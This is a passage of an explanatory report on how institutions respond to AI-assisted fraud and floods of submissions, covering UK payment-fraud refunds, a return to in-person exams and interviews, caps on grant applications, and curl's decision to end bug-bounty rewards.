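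A common worry is that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and Frontier Economics found no sign that customers' behaviour had changed. This is weak evidence, though, because only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew the scheme existed.

Silvija Krupena of the payments company RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that the UK had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The evaluation, published five months later, suggests this is too harsh, but the scheme is expensive and some fraud may have moved elsewhere. The scheme costs payment firms an extra £44–56 million a year in prevention and administration. Losses to scams involving international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that £39 million increase was fraud displaced by the scheme, the net fall in fraud would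 be £34 million a year, less than the scheme's cost. With Frontier Economics' higher estimate of a £91 million fall, which allows for frauds that victims had not yet reported, the scheme would roughly break even. It could still be worthwhile if AI would otherwise have increased fraud, as the evaluators think likely.

The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 on the scheme's uneven results, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Singapore makes phone companies liable as well as banks. Since December 2024, a bank there that neglects certain duties must cover a phishing victim's loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company has not, the phone company pays. If both have complied, the customer bears the loss. The rules don't cover payments that victims made themselves.

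### Exams and interviews in person

Supervision can show that a particular person did the work, which written work alone no longer can. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, ended most remote exams in March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and the association said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point" (Kingsley Napley, *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams*, 2026). The body that runs the US law school entrance test announced in 2025 that most candidates would have to take it in person from August 2026.

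Universities have moved in the same direction, though less uniformly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales of the "blue books" American students use for handwritten exams had risen by more than 30% at Texas A&M University that school year, and by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, over two academic years. The University of Sydney supervises some assessments and generally lets students use AI in the rest, because it can't enforce a ban there.

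Exam halls are harder for some students to reach. ACCA students told PQ Magazine (*Remote exams U-turn*) that there was one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon and Cornwall, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. ACCA still allows remote exams for medical reasons or where no centre is available, but these complaints suggest many people with a distant centre don't qualify. Candidates can also cheat in a hall by hiding an earpiece or sending someone who looks like them.

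Employers have brought back in-person interviews for similar reasons. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person. In August *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco and McKinsey had also reintroduced in-person interviews, and that at one Dallas recruiting firm the share of employers asking for them had risen from 5% to 30% in a year. In a survey of 3,000 job seekers by the research company Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, such as having someone else pose as them.

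Travelling to an interview is hard for applicants who live far away, care for someone or have a disability. An employer can limit the burden by meeting only the last few candidates and paying their fares, although that does not help with the large number of applications at the start. For a remote job, the employer also has to make sure that the person who attended the interview is the one who later logs in, for example by handing over the work laptop and registering its passkey at the meeting.

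### Caps on grant applications

Funders can't interview everyone who applies, so some limit the number of applications. NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, reported that some lead researchers had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now considers at most six a year from each lead researcher and rejects applications that AI has substantially written (NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025)). NIH noted that relatively few researchers had averaged more than six a year, so the cap prevents extreme cases but can't do much about a general rise in applications.

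Twelve research funders in six countries received 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025 than in 2022, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* That is a rise of about 34% from 2024 to 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI played a significant part but accept that there could be other explanations.

A cap strict enough to reduce the total is much harder to impose, as the European Research Council (ERC) found in April 2026. Some of its review panels, which used to handle 50 to 150 proposals, were receiving more than 250. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) announced, without mentioning AI, that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer before reapplying. More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter arguing that the longer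 waits would discourage bold ideas, and senior scientists said they would penalise people early in their careers (Times Higher Education, *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*, 2026). Within two weeks the council had dropped the change for its four main types of grant, keeping wider limits only for Synergy Grants, which fund teams (Research Information, *ERC backtracks on resubmission rule changes after community response*, 2026).

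### Rewards and fees for bug reports

The curl project tried removing the reward for submitting. Its maintainers had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws, an average of about $1,150 each. Someone who expects a report to succeed with probability *p*, for a reward *R*, profits when

$$pR > c + t$$

where *c* is the cost of producing the report and *t* is any fee for submitting it. In 2025, when fewer than 5% of reports were valid, an average report was worth at most $57 to its sender. That is a poor return on a day's work but an excellent one on a few minutes with a chatbot. At the earlier success rate of 15%, a report was worth about $170, so a fee of $60 would have made the typical 2025 report unprofitable and still left a good researcher with a profit.

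In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) explains why curl ended its rewards in January instead of charging a fee to submit reports. International payments and refunds would have added work for the project, and a fee would have kept out some people with genuine findings. Reports fell sharply at first, but by the middle of the year they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of valid reports back at 15–16%, even though nearly all of them showed signs of AI help.

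Ending the rewards can't fully explain the better reports, because AI tools were improving at the same time and the project changed its reporting platform twice. Rewards alone don't explain the earlier flood either, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no such increase. The maintainers now have more work than before, because every valid report needs a fix and a public notice. AI's success at finding bugs has also caused trouble for reward schemes. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in spring 2026, saying that discoveries were outpacing the capacity to fix them (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Node.js lost its rewards as a result.

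### Who bears the fees and caps

A $60 fee that is trivial for a salaried security researcher may deter a student in a poor country. Caps and vouching rules also favour people with a track record. Since January 2026, the largest preprint server for physics and computer science has required most first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author, because a university email address is no longer enough. Rees and Wilsdon warn that AI tools for shortlisting grant applicants could similarly concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

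Organisers can charge for repeated submissions and leave single ones free. The AI conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper in 2026 but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper under review, so a newcomer with one paper paid nothing.

This type of exemption, like any cap, works only if each name belongs to a different person. Before ending its rewards, curl tried banning people who sent AI-written junk, but they could open a new account the next day (LWN). Academics can't invent colleagues so easily, but when NIH proposed limiting how many grants one researcher may hold, respondents warned that researchers could put a colleague's name on a project and keep control of it themselves (NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026)).
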